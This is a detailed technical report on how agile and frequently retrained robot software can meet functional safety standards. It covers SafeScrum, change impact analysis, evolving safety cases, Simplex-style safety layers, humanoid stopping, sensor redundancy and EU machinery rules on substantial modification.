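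Neither DO-178C nor IEC 61508 fixes the order of work. *FTP1050 Agile Methodology* (2024), an unofficial paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a DO-178C user group, confirms that DO-178C neither prescribes nor bans any life cycle. In a companion paper, the Forum explains that the objectives appear in waterfall order only because that was a reasonable way to list them. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, also allows any life cycle that meets its objectives.

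The standards do insist on traceability and independence. *Traceability* means that engineers can follow links in both directions between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This makes it easier to spot requirements without tests and code that no requirement explains. *Independence* means that the person who checks an item did not write it. Quality assurance staff also need the authority to get problems corrected. Many agile teams mix these roles, so they have to separate them for safety work.

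The Forum's paper describes a useful way to combine free experimentation with formal evidence. Early in a project, a team can build and try versions informally, but none of those trials counts towards certification. When a version is mature enough, the team sets a *baseline*, an approved and recorded configuration that it may change only through a formal procedure. Reviews and tests count from then on. A robot maker could therefore try thirty versions of a program in the laboratory and do the paperwork only for the one it wants to ship. Any later change to the baseline requires an assessment of its effects, which may include undoing work from earlier cycles.

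### SafeScrum, step by step

Researchers in Norway developed SafeScrum to make Scrum acceptable under IEC 61508. In *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software*, Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2012) checked whether a Scrum team would satisfy each of the 372 items in the software part of the standard. At first, 49 were in doubt. They then moved most of the planning and all of the system-level safety analysis out of Scrum, which left 15, mainly about documents and planning, that would require flexibility from both the team and the assessor. One of the three researchers was a certified assessor, so the count draws on an assessor's judgment, though other assessors might be stricter.

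Before the first sprint, the team describes the system and its surroundings, analyses the hazards and risks, sets the overall safety requirements, and decides how reliable each safety function must be. For the warehouse arm, the team would require a stop whenever a person enters the aisle and set a limit on how often that stop may fail.

The team then keeps separate backlogs for ordinary functions and safety requirements because, in the researchers' experience, safety requirements stay fairly stable while functional ones change a lot. Cross-references connect the two backlogs. For example, "move boxes faster" might refer to "stop before a person arrives", so that anyone who picks up the first item can see that it affects the second.

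Each sprint is a small V. Developers typically write the tests before the code. They record the trace links as they work and, at the end, validate the new software for both function and safety. An independent safety validator can take part in this validation and in the team's review of the sprint. The external assessor normally doesn't attend every sprint, but the team calls the assessor in as soon as it finds a deviation from the standard or is unsure what the standard means. A final safety validation of the whole system follows the last sprint. Stålhane and his co-authors expected it to be shorter than usual because so much checking had already happened, but they had not measured this.

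Certifiers seem to have accepted the idea. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation behind SafeScrum, reports on its web page *SafeScrum* that several certification bodies said in 2015 that they would accept the method. Voting on the third edition of the standard's software part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new edition adds requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken, and agile teams already do this in every sprint.

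The two backlogs suit the warehouse arm better than a walking robot. "Do not fall on anyone" is a very stable safety requirement, but almost every change to how a biped moves would need a cross-reference to it, so keeping the backlogs separate would save very little work.

### What does a change impact analysis contain?

Before engineers change a certified system, IEC 61508 requires them to work out what else the change will affect, but it gives hardly any guidance on how. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues propose a procedure in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* and report that inadequate analyses have delayed products by months and even years.

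The engineers start from the trace links and list everything the change touches, including code, manuals, tests and earlier hazard analyses. They assess the risks of making the change and of not making it. They make sure the people involved know the code, the testing and the users' needs, and then plan the necessary checks. In their report, they name the participants and their experience, describe any new abnormal behaviour, list the documents that need updating, and state which phase of development the project must return to. If the warehouse team changes only a log message, it might go back to coding, but if it makes the arm swing wider, it has to go back to the hazard analysis.

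Companies usually complete a change impact analysis before development starts. In *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software*, Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues suggest doing a shorter version first and the rest during the sprints. The team checks whether each item's detailed design affects safety when it plans a sprint, and checks again when the customer revises the backlog at the end of the sprint. For a simple change, a developer records why it is simple. Other changes need a trace through the code, a review and a written decision. The assessor later receives these records. The method was still a proposal when they described it, although two pilot projects had begun.

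The weak point is the judgement that a change is simple. Lindvall and Sandahl, cited in the same paper, found that software engineers tend to analyse a change's impact by intuition and that many fail to predict its full effect.

A team can analyse every change correctly and still miss a hazard that several changes create together. Suppose the arm's scanner stops it with 20 centimetres to spare when someone approaches at 1.6 metres per second. Over three sprints, the team makes the arm faster, then allows heavier boxes, then filters the scanner signal to avoid false alarms. Each change makes the arm stop a twentieth of a second later, and in that time the person walks another 8 centimetres. Each change would be acceptable on its own, but together they use up 24 centimetres, so the person reaches the arm before it stops.

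To catch this, the team has to compare each change with the remaining margin, not the original one, and test the whole system again before release. SafeScrum's final validation serves that purpose. Short cycles can also help, because engineers see the parts working together sooner than they would in a waterfall project. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen cite two practitioners who found most of their hazards as the system evolved. Their experience is encouraging, but it also means that the analysis done before the first sprint missed most of those hazards.

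### Generating the documents automatically

Much of the paperwork is a record of who changed what, when, and which test covers the change. Engineers often assemble this record by hand at the end of a project, which makes frequent releases impractical.

Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva (2025), in *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations*, describe tools that collect the records during development. Their process splits the single large V into a series of "micro-Vs", each covering a few related requirements. When a developer submits a change for review, one tool copies any new requirements into the requirements database, updates the tables of trace links and flags unexpected changes to files. At the end of a sprint or release, another tool gathers the records into a package that could go to the certifier. People still write the requirements, designs and tests,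 and someone checks the package by hand before it leaves the company.

So far the tools produce two of the documents that DO-178C requires: the software requirements and the index of the files in a given version. Ribeiro and his co-authors consider the rest trivial by comparison. They developed the tools over three years with specialists from one company and say automation drastically reduces manual effort, but they give no figures for the hours saved.

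*CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025) presents a tool that automates part of the impact analysis. The tool takes a change request and maps the affected requirements, code and tests. It is a proof of concept, and nobody has yet qualified it under DO-330, the companion standard for software tools. Qualification matters if engineers stop checking the tool's output, because a fault in the tool could then hide a fault in the aircraft.

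Complete links also don't guarantee good tests. A tool can confirm that the arm's stopping requirement has a test, but an engineer has to notice if that test only ever uses an empty gripper.

Formal mathematics can close some of this gap. Bezzecchi, Crisafulli and colleagues (2018), in *Making Agile Development Processes fit for V-style Certification Procedures*, report that returning to a finished phase of a railway certification takes months. They put the requirements, definitions and proofs for a train's distance sensor into one set of documents that a computer checks for consistency. Engineers can then change the documents daily and quickly see which proofs or links no longer hold. One proof shows how often the system must read the sensor to avoid missing a tooth on the rotating wheel, under the stated assumption that the train's wheels hardly slip on the track. The computer can check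 that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but someone still has to check whether the assumption holds in conditions such as wet leaves on the track.

### Safety cases that change with each release

A change may invalidate the safety case even if every document is up to date. Jaradat and Salameh explain in *A Safety-Centric Change Management Framework by Tailoring Agile and V-Model Processes* that a change can refute a claim in the case or undermine the evidence for one. For example, speeding up the warehouse arm can do both.

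SINTEF found that some manufacturers issued their safety case up to six months after writing the last code. With a six-month delay, a team with monthly releases would finish each safety case after customers had stopped using the version it covers. SINTEF proposes the *Agile Safety Case*, which a team starts on the first day of the project and extends as the software grows. *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, by Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane, adapts 50 common agile practices to the safety standards and uses this kind of safety case to hold the evidence.

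UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, extends the idea to products in service. It mainly covers driverless vehicles, but a robot maker can borrow from it. The maker has to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, but the standard doesn't set a required number of test miles or a pass mark for driving skill. The maker also has to attach *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) to the claims in the safety case. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer valid as it stands, and the maker has to investigate even if nobody was hurt.

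For the warehouse arm, the claim might be that it always stops with room to spare. A suitable indicator is the share of stops that leave less than 5 centimetres of clearance, with a threshold of one in 10,000. This would have revealed the shrinking margin after the second of the three changes, when a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second had 4 centimetres left. It can also be measured quickly. A fleet of 100 arms, each making 50 protective stops per shift over two shifts, produces 10,000 stops a day. Three days without a stop under 5 centimetres would show with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three, that the rate is below one in 10,000.

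But an SPI can only use what the machine records. If the scanner misses a worker altogether, there is no stop to measure, so the maker needs a second sensor or reports from staff to find out about the miss. The data also arrive only after people have started working beside the new version, so SPIs are good for finding mistakes in a safety case but can't replace the evidence needed before release.

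### What have studies measured?

The most detailed comparison comes from a company that makes flight control systems. In *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, Umer (2025) compared two level A projects for the same aircraft. A team of 28 used an adapted form of Scrum to build autopilot functions in seven months. A team of 25 using the waterfall method took nearly nine months to build a system that prevents collisions with the ground.

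Umer reports that the Scrum team spent 76 per cent less effort per software requirement and had less than half as many defects per requirement. But Umer acknowledges that the Scrum team also divided its work into much smaller requirements, which lowers both figures. Both projects began with a list of system requirements from the aircraft's engineers, so one can recalculate the figures per system requirement.

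| | Scrum project | Waterfall project |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | 18 | 12 |
| Software requirements (functional) | 74 | 22 |
| Hours per software requirement | 17 | 72 |
| Hours per system requirement (recalculated) | 70 | 132 |
| Defects per software requirement | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Defects per system requirement (recalculated) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average days to find a defect | 6 | 24 |
| Average days to fix a defect | 4 | 18 |
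| Defects found after release | 0 | 2 |

The saving in effort falls from 76 to 47 per cent, and the advantage in defects disappears. Even this comparison is rough, because some of the autopilot's system requirements belonged partly to other equipment. The hours also look too low to cover everything the teams did, at about 45 per person over seven months in the Scrum project. The times to find and fix defects are more convincing, since they don't depend on how anyone divides up the requirements. But with one project of each kind, the difference may come from the people or the product.

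Scrum also had drawbacks. In a survey of the team, 70 per cent said repeating verification in every sprint duplicated work. The company had to agree in advance with the certification authority when the authority would review the evidence, and final approval still came at the end. The IET, a British engineering institution, likewise advises companies to clear any move to agile development with their regulator first.

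*Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments* (Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues, 2013) is an older case study of QUMAS, an Irish company that makes software for regulated industries such as pharmaceuticals. According to the University of Limerick, the adapted method added to Scrum a quality assurance role independent of the developers, a check that finished tasks comply with the rules, and a formal report whenever a task doesn't comply. In Umer's view, the study shows that agile quality management can work under regulation, but doesn't make clear how its records support a certification audit. Umer also describes a two-year trial of SafeScrum on a fire detection system, which found that the team needed to include quality assurance people.

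None of these studies compares accident rates. The two defects that escaped from Umer's waterfall project are the closest thing to a safety outcome, and Umer doesn't say whether either was dangerous. Accidents from level A software are so rare that comparing two projects could never reveal a difference. The studies support the claim that agile teams can satisfy the standards, perhaps faster, but they don't show whether the teams' products are safer.

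Robot makers can also learn little about hardware from them. Umer's company was adding software to a flight control system it had already developed and certified, and some of the team pointed out that flight-testing every sprint's result would cost too much. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen suggest running early versions on mock-ups and in simulation. A robot maker can't redesign a gearbox every two weeks either, so it would probably do best to keep each hardware version for several months and run several software sprints on it. When a new gearbox arrives, the team has to measure the stopping distances again, regardless of the sprint schedule.

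### Controllers without written requirements

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a line of code to the requirement behind it. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set by training, and an engineer can't trace any one of them to a requirement. Requirements can therefore be traced only to the network as a whole.

This also weakens the usual measures of test thoroughness. DO-178C requires developers of level A software to show that their tests exercise every decision in the code. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in loops, so a few tests can exercise all of it without showing whether the network recognises a crouching worker.

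Retraining weakens impact analysis most, because teams trace a change to find out which tests they can skip, and after retraining they can't safely skip any. They can still put the training data, the training program and the finished network under change control, and rerun every behavioural test on each new version. This produces an orderly record and catches known problems, but it doesn't reduce the number of test hours needed to show that serious failures are rare.

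*Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 53 specialists, most of them academics. It found no generally accepted framework for linking evidence to safety claims in robotics, and notes that developers still regard field tests as the gold standard. It also describes learned components as opaque, with only weak guarantees about how they will interact with the surrounding conventional software.

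## Can a small certified safety layer leave the rest of the robot free to change?

A small safety layer can leave most of a fixed arm's software free to change, because brakes can stop the arm whatever its main controller is doing. The layer is separate from the controller, monitors it, and overrides it when the robot reaches a limit. Engineers gather thorough evidence that the layer works but make no safety claims about the controller, so nobody has to trace a neural network's weights to written requirements. Walking robots benefit less, because stopping one safely also takes complicated software.

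### The Simplex design

The best-known version is *Simplex*, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one if a small, proven program stops it from adding, deleting or altering items and then checks that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, and the programmers can replace the fast program as often as they like.

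There is often no way to tell whether a robot's motor command is correct, so Simplex checks the state that the command would lead to. It has three parts: an unproven main controller, a simple backup that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which one drives the robot. The main controller keeps control only while the backup could still bring the robot to a safe state.

Suppose the warehouse arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and its brakes need 15 centimetres to stop it. If the monitor checks every twentieth of a second, the arm travels 5 centimetres between checks, so the monitor has to apply the brakes while at least 20 centimetres remain. Control engineers use the term *recoverable region* for the set of states from which the backup can still succeed. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and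 colleagues find this region with barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs that a system starting on one side of a line will not cross it.

The backup can be much less capable than the main controller because it only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the robot's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old one can handle.

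Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or backup, that both run on time, and that the backup works despite any fault the designers have assumed. A safety program that shares a computer with the learned policy fails the first requirement unless something isolates it from the policy's faults.

### Slowing down before the limit

A Simplex monitor hands over control all at once. A *control barrier function* restricts the robot gradually. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that measures how far the robot is inside its limit, for example the distance in metres between the arm and the boundary. They then require that

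rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

The maximum rate at which the robot may use up its margin is proportional to the margin left. With *α* set to 2 per second, the arm may approach the boundary at up to 2 metres per second from a metre away, 1 metre per second from half a metre, and 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. At the boundary, it may not go any further. A filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any that would break this limit with the closest command that satisfies it.

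The brakes have to be strong enough for the chosen *α*. An arm that follows the limit exactly slows down at a rate of *α* times its speed. The brakes in the example slow the arm by about 3.3 metres per second every second, so *α* can be at most about 3.3 when the arm moves at 1 metre per second, and half that at 2 metres per second.

*Can I join you?* (2026) applies such a filter to a group of humanoids, one of which a person steers remotely. The filter can correct only the autonomous robots, so they have to allow for whatever the steered one does. A robot near a worker likewise has to allow for what the worker does. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests a filter on a real 1.8-metre, 100 kg humanoid. The filter recalculates 2,000 times a second, and the tests include keeping the hands within set boundaries during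 tai chi movements and avoiding obstacles while a person operates the robot remotely.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) review the drawbacks of these filters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* before choosing Simplex for their own robot. Near the limit, tiny changes can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors. Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. Finding a valid *h* for a complicated robot with limited motor strength is still an open problem.

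### How close may a person come?

The most common limit for robots near people is a separation distance. Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then travels 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. The engineers add 0.2 metres for measurement errors and outstretched hands.

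- The person walks for the whole 0.4 seconds: 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m
- The arm moves at full speed during the reaction time: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- The arm travels while braking: 0.15 m
- Margin: 0.20 m

The total is 1.09 metres, so the layer has to trigger the stop while the person is at least that far away. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, has a simpler formula for stationary machines, which multiplies the person's speed by the total stopping time and adds an allowance for reaching past the sensor. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that the calculation for a walking robot must also include the robot's own approach speed.

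The table shows how changes to the arm affect the distance, assuming that it brakes at a constant rate.

| Change | Reaction time | Stopping time | Braking travel | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 1.09 m |
| New task policy, same speed limit | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 1.09 m |
| Slower sensor | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 1.35 m |
| Heavier tool that makes the arm brake a third less sharply | 0.1 s | 0.45 s | 0.23 m | 1.41 m |
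| Speed limit raised to 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.6 s | 0.60 m | 2.12 m |

The scanner's distance remains long enough under a new task policy only if the layer itself measures the arm's speed and position and enforces limits on both. With such a layer, the overnight policy that swung the arm wider and faster could no longer make the distance too short, because the layer would limit the arm to 1 metre per second and keep it inside its zone. The policy might then move fewer boxes than the old one because it kept running into the limits, but that is a failure at the task, which the team can discover at little expense.

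A heavier tool or a slower sensor changes the physical values in the calculation, so the engineers must measure and calculate again. A heavier tool may also exceed the contact-force limits. A worn brake has the same effect as a heavier tool, even though the design is unchanged.

Companies already sell this kind of layer for fixed arms. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) announces an add-on that lets an existing arm run at full speed when the area is clear, slows it as someone approaches and stops it if they come too close.

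### Aircraft and a nuclear store

Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones. It describes how to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions with a monitor and a recovery function. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had already funded a three-year project on the idea. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a presentation on that work, explains that the project was needed because existing methods could not certify highly complex autonomous systems to the required level. The project started from Simplex and added several possible recovery actions. Sha describes a similar division in an aircraft's flight controls, where a guidance system certified only to level C steers an autopilot certified to level A.

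*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a safety layer built for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate safety program applies one rule, that the robot must stop if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A third program passes on the navigation commands unless the safety program has requested a stop, in which case it replaces them with a command for zero speed.

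The researchers verified the logic of both safety parts mathematically. One tool explored every possible run of the safety program and confirmed that whenever the program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. Another proved that a stop request always overrides the navigation commands, but only for a simplified model of the software, not the code on the robot. In simulation, the safety layer intervened so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time they moved cones and barrels into its path.

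But "eventually" sets no deadline, and 5 centimetres leaves little time. A robot with the arm's reaction time and brakes could stop within that distance only if it was moving at 0.33 metres per second or less. The safety program also shared its laser sensor and computer with the navigation software, so one fault could have disabled both programs. Benjumea and her co-authors call the robot a proof of concept and say that a final version should separate the two. They also note that a robot may still be unsafe if it stops next to something dangerous.

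### When the robot differs from the model

A proof about the backup applies to a mathematical model of the robot, and the real robot may behave differently. Jäger and colleagues measured how much this matters on a wheeled robot designed to deliver parcels along pavements, which had to stay within 1 metre of its path. To test the safety layer, they made the main controller steer the wrong way, so that the monitor had to detect the error and switch to a backup.

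In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor needed to look only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. Over 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. With the same look-ahead, the real robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres. A more detailed simulation with slipping wheels had already shown the problem, but the simulated robot strayed only 2 to 3 metres on a path where the real one strayed at least 5.

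A longer look-ahead fixed this. The real robot still broke the limit three times with a look-ahead of half a second, but at 0.75 seconds it stayed within 0.69 metres. The layer intervened 70 times at that setting without a violation. By the rule of three, up to about 4 per cent of interventions could still fail, so the result supports the design but falls far short of what a certifier would want for protecting people.

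The computing times are encouraging for a fail-fast team. Verifying one backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and nobody has to repeat that when the main controller changes. On the robot, each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most about 4 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds available.

### Learning under limits

Jäger and colleagues also tested the layer with a neural network controller that had learned to drive by imitating recordings of a person steering the robot. In three runs on an urban test track, the layer intervened about once per run, for at most about a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The network had finished learning before the test, so the result shows that a safety layer can contain a trained controller's mistakes, but not that a robot can safely learn by trial and error on real hardware.

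Trial-and-error learning is harder to contain, because the robot has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, warn that a robot learning this way may violate safety requirements while a person is working with it. A safety layer can block dangerous attempts, and the team can study the record of each near miss. But if the layer corrects every mistake without any signal to the policy, the policy may never learn to avoid them, so the team should penalize the policy for each intervention during training. According to NVIDIA, Agility Robotics trains Digit's balance controller in simulation, which avoids much of the problem.

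How often the layer fails also depends on how often a new policy triggers it. Suppose the layer fails once in 10,000 interventions. If the policy needs one intervention a day, the layer will fail about once in 27 years. If a new policy needs 1,000 a day, the layer will fail about once every ten days, even though the layer is unchanged. A safety case for the layer therefore needs a limit on the rate of interventions, and the team has to check each new policy against that limit.

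### A biped has no simple backup

Simplex needs a backup that is simpler than the main controller, but a biped's backup has to keep it balanced.

Agility Robotics added an external safety controller to an early version of its Digit robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new hazard. The company later moved the controller on board, where it can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision, and made Digit come to a controlled stop if it loses communication. Even so, the company kept every deployed robot behind barriers.

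Ding and colleagues at Siemens traced the problem to the robot's balancing software by building everything around the robot from certified parts. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell with a light curtain across the open side, a safety controller and a wireless safety link. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, two monitored switches cut the power, and the whole chain has a calculated rate of one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years. In the humanoid's cell, the balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for it.

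The engineers cut communications in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With only 12 trials, the true rate of falls could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A person walks 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds, so the robot needs about twice the arm's separation distance, even before adding the robot's own movement or the length of its fall.

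Ding and colleagues explain that an abrupt halt can knock a biped over, and that a biped on one leg has to put its other foot down before it can stand still. The stopping time therefore depends on when in its stride the robot receives the stop command.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, try to predict whether an emergency stop will work. Three of the Siemens engineers also took part. The researchers take states from the robot's logs, simulate an emergency stop from each one and record whether the robot ends up standing without a fall or forbidden collision. They train a neural network on the results and focus further simulations on the cases it gets wrong, which tend to lie near the border between success and failure. On the real G1, the network continuously estimates the chance of a successful stop, and the robot stops early if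 that chance drops too low.

This follows the Simplex rule of switching while the backup can still succeed, but it relies on an estimated probability instead of a proof. It also gives up some of the freedom a safety layer is supposed to provide, because Sun and colleagues train the monitor for a known task and the states the robot normally passes through while doing it. A new task policy may put the robot into unfamiliar postures, and then the team has to check the monitor again and perhaps retrain it.

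### Detecting the person

A separation distance protects only people the sensor detects. Anyone who breaks a light curtain's beam triggers the stop, whatever they are wearing. A mobile robot has no fixed opening to guard, so makers are turning to cameras and neural networks.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, it uses new sensors and AI to detect people and stops or sits down if necessary. The company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours with customers, but those hours provide little evidence about working without barriers, because the earlier models worked behind them.

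NVIDIA's computer for Digit handles safety decisions on a part of the chip with its own power supply and clock. In the company's system for cameras mounted around a workplace, a second program checks for blocked lenses, lost connections and scenes unlike the training data. If it finds any, the robot switches to a safe mode. These checks should catch a failed light or a cloud of steam, but they may not catch the error when the network misses a worker crouching behind a pallet in a clear, well-lit picture.

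The same system can also switch off a forklift's own safety sensors while it loads a trailer, provided the cameras show nobody in the loading area. This avoids unnecessary stops, but if the cameras miss someone, the sensors that might have detected that person are off.

A learned detector brings back, on a smaller scale, the testing problem that the safety layer was meant to avoid. The team can keep one version of the detector for years while changing the task policy every night, which gives them time to gather evidence about the detector.

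### Hot coffee and knives

Some hazards depend little on the robot's speed or its distance from people. If the warehouse arm carried an open mug of coffee, the protective stop in the example could spill it and scald the person the stop was meant to protect. The stop would tilt the coffee's surface by about 19 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the coffee would rise about 1.4 centimetres on one side, and sloshing could take it higher.

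A speed limit meant to make contact harmless doesn't work when the robot is holding a knife, though a separation distance still does if the robot always stops before anyone is within reach. If a new policy teaches a general-purpose robot to pick up knives, the safety layer needs a rule about what the robot is holding and a sensor that can identify it.

*Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) proposes building the safety layer from the hazard analysis. For each serious hazard, engineers write a safety requirement, and a separate "Safety Protection System" enforces it while the robot works. The researchers tested the system on a simulated service robot with faults introduced into its sensors and controllers, and report that it consistently identified and handled the controller faults. Such a system can enforce rules about hot drinks as well as speed, but it covers only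 hazards that someone has thought of. Benjumea and colleagues likewise limit their method to safety properties that engineers can state explicitly, and these are easier to state for a nuclear store than for a kitchen.

### Certifying while the robot runs

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, went further in *Just-In-Time Certification* and proposed moving part of certification from the design stage to the moment of use. Eder and colleagues explain how this could work for robots that learn. Engineers write the safety requirements in a form that a computer can check, then derive a monitor from them. As the robot works, the monitor blocks any behaviour that would violate a requirement. It has to check only what the robot is doing now, which is far less than everything the robot might ever do.

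This would suit overnight retraining, since no assessor would need to review each new policy. But experts would still have to decide which checks the computer should run. Eder and colleagues point out that experts identify hazards separately for each task, and conclude that each newly learnt task needs its own safety assurance. If a worker teaches the arm to open boxes with a blade, the monitor will still enforce the requirements that experts wrote for an arm without one. Blocking an action also helps only if the robot can do something safe instead.

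### Several cheap sensors or one certified one?

In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues that "safety-rated" components raise costs and limit performance, and that robot makers should instead rely on redundancy, combining several cheaper sensors of different types and validating the whole safety function. Sharif is a founder of 3Laws, a robot safety company, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The argument has some support in ISO 13849-1, where the rating applies to a complete safety function and a second channel counts toward it.

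Redundancy can fail in unexpected ways, however. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines shut down, and the crew discovered that the aircraft was critically low on fuel and landed at Amsterdam. The aircraft had two fuel computers that compared their condition, and the healthier one was supposed to send its data to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and the comparison picked the one that could not send data.

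Shared causes also limit how much a second sensor helps. Suppose each of two sensors fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the system checks for faults every day. If the failures were independent, both sensors would be out of action together only about once in 400 million hours. But if a tenth of the failures affect both at once, the conservative figure Ding and colleagues use, the pair fails about once in a million hours. Adding more sensors of the same kind would barely improve on that. Using different types, as Sharif recommends, should reduce shared failures, but the maker has to show that it does.

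ISO 13849-1 therefore requires evidence before redundancy counts toward a rating. Ding and colleagues explain that the designer has to show what share of dangerous faults the system detects and score at least 65 points on a checklist of measures against failures with a shared cause. Without fault detection, one sensor could fail unnoticed and leave the arm relying on the other. A maker can earn a good rating with cheap sensors, but it has to do the analysis that the supplier of a certified scanner has already done, and revisit it whenever it changes a sensor.

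## What happens to an approval when the robot changes after sale?

An approval is based on evidence about one version of a machine, and a software update can replace that version overnight in every unit the maker has sold. Some laws then require a new assessment, and others let the maker get future changes approved in advance. Under American vehicle law, regulators mostly act after signs of trouble appear.

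Suppose an update sent to customers makes the warehouse arm drop fewer boxes and also raises the speed limit in its safety layer from 1 to 2 metres per second. With the braking figures used earlier, the scanner must now trigger a stop when a person is 2.12 metres away instead of 1.09. A surgical robot or a driverless van could receive the same kind of update, but different laws would apply.

| Law | What triggers a new review | Evidence | Who decides |
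|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law | An unplanned change that raises a risk and calls for certain new safeguards | A new risk assessment, technical file and declaration | Whoever made the change, plus an outside body for some machines |
| US medical device law | A significant change outside a plan approved in advance | A new application (changes inside the plan only have to pass its tests) | The regulator approves the plan, then the maker applies it |
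| UN vehicle rules | An update that affects an approved system | Software records and, if necessary, new tests | A national approval authority |
| US vehicle law | Signs of a defect after sale | Crash reports, complaints and investigations | The maker at first, but the regulator can order a recall |

### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Union's machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a physical or digital change, made after the machine was sold or put into service, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also make it necessary to add either guards or protective devices that require changes to the machine's safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

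Suppose the integrator that installed the arm writes the update, and the manufacturer did not plan for it. If the aisle is now too close and the customer needs a fence with an interlocked gate, the modification is substantial because someone has to connect the gate to the safety controller. It is also substantial if the arm needs stronger floor fixings, which is quite possible because doubling its speed quadruples its kinetic energy. But if the existing scanner can monitor a wider area, the integrator may only have to change a setting. Read literally, the definition would not cover that change, even though the arm moves twice as fast and a wrong setting could injure someone.

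Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine and declares on their own responsibility that it complies. A private owner who alters a home robot for personal use is exempt. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they change a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

For fail-fast developers, the most useful words in the definition are "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". If the arm's original risk assessment covered speeds up to 2 metres per second and its manual gave the separation distance for each speed, the maker could release the update once its own checks were complete. A vague promise of future improvements should not be enough, because the regulation counts foreseen digital modifications as part of a machine's lifetime and the maker has to aim to eliminate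 risks throughout that lifetime. But the regulation doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be.

The regulation therefore allows very frequent updates within limits that the maker has already assessed. It is less effective at catching gradual change. Ten unplanned updates that each raise the speed by about 7 per cent would double it, and perhaps none of them alone would require a new guard. The company making the change also decides whether it is substantial, and the authorities may not review that decision until someone complains or gets hurt.

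### Safety functions that learn

The regulation is stricter about machine learning in safety functions. It requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and of such systems built into a machine. This requirement covers a person detector that keeps learning if it triggers the protective stop, but not grasping software that learns if a separate, conventional safety layer protects people.

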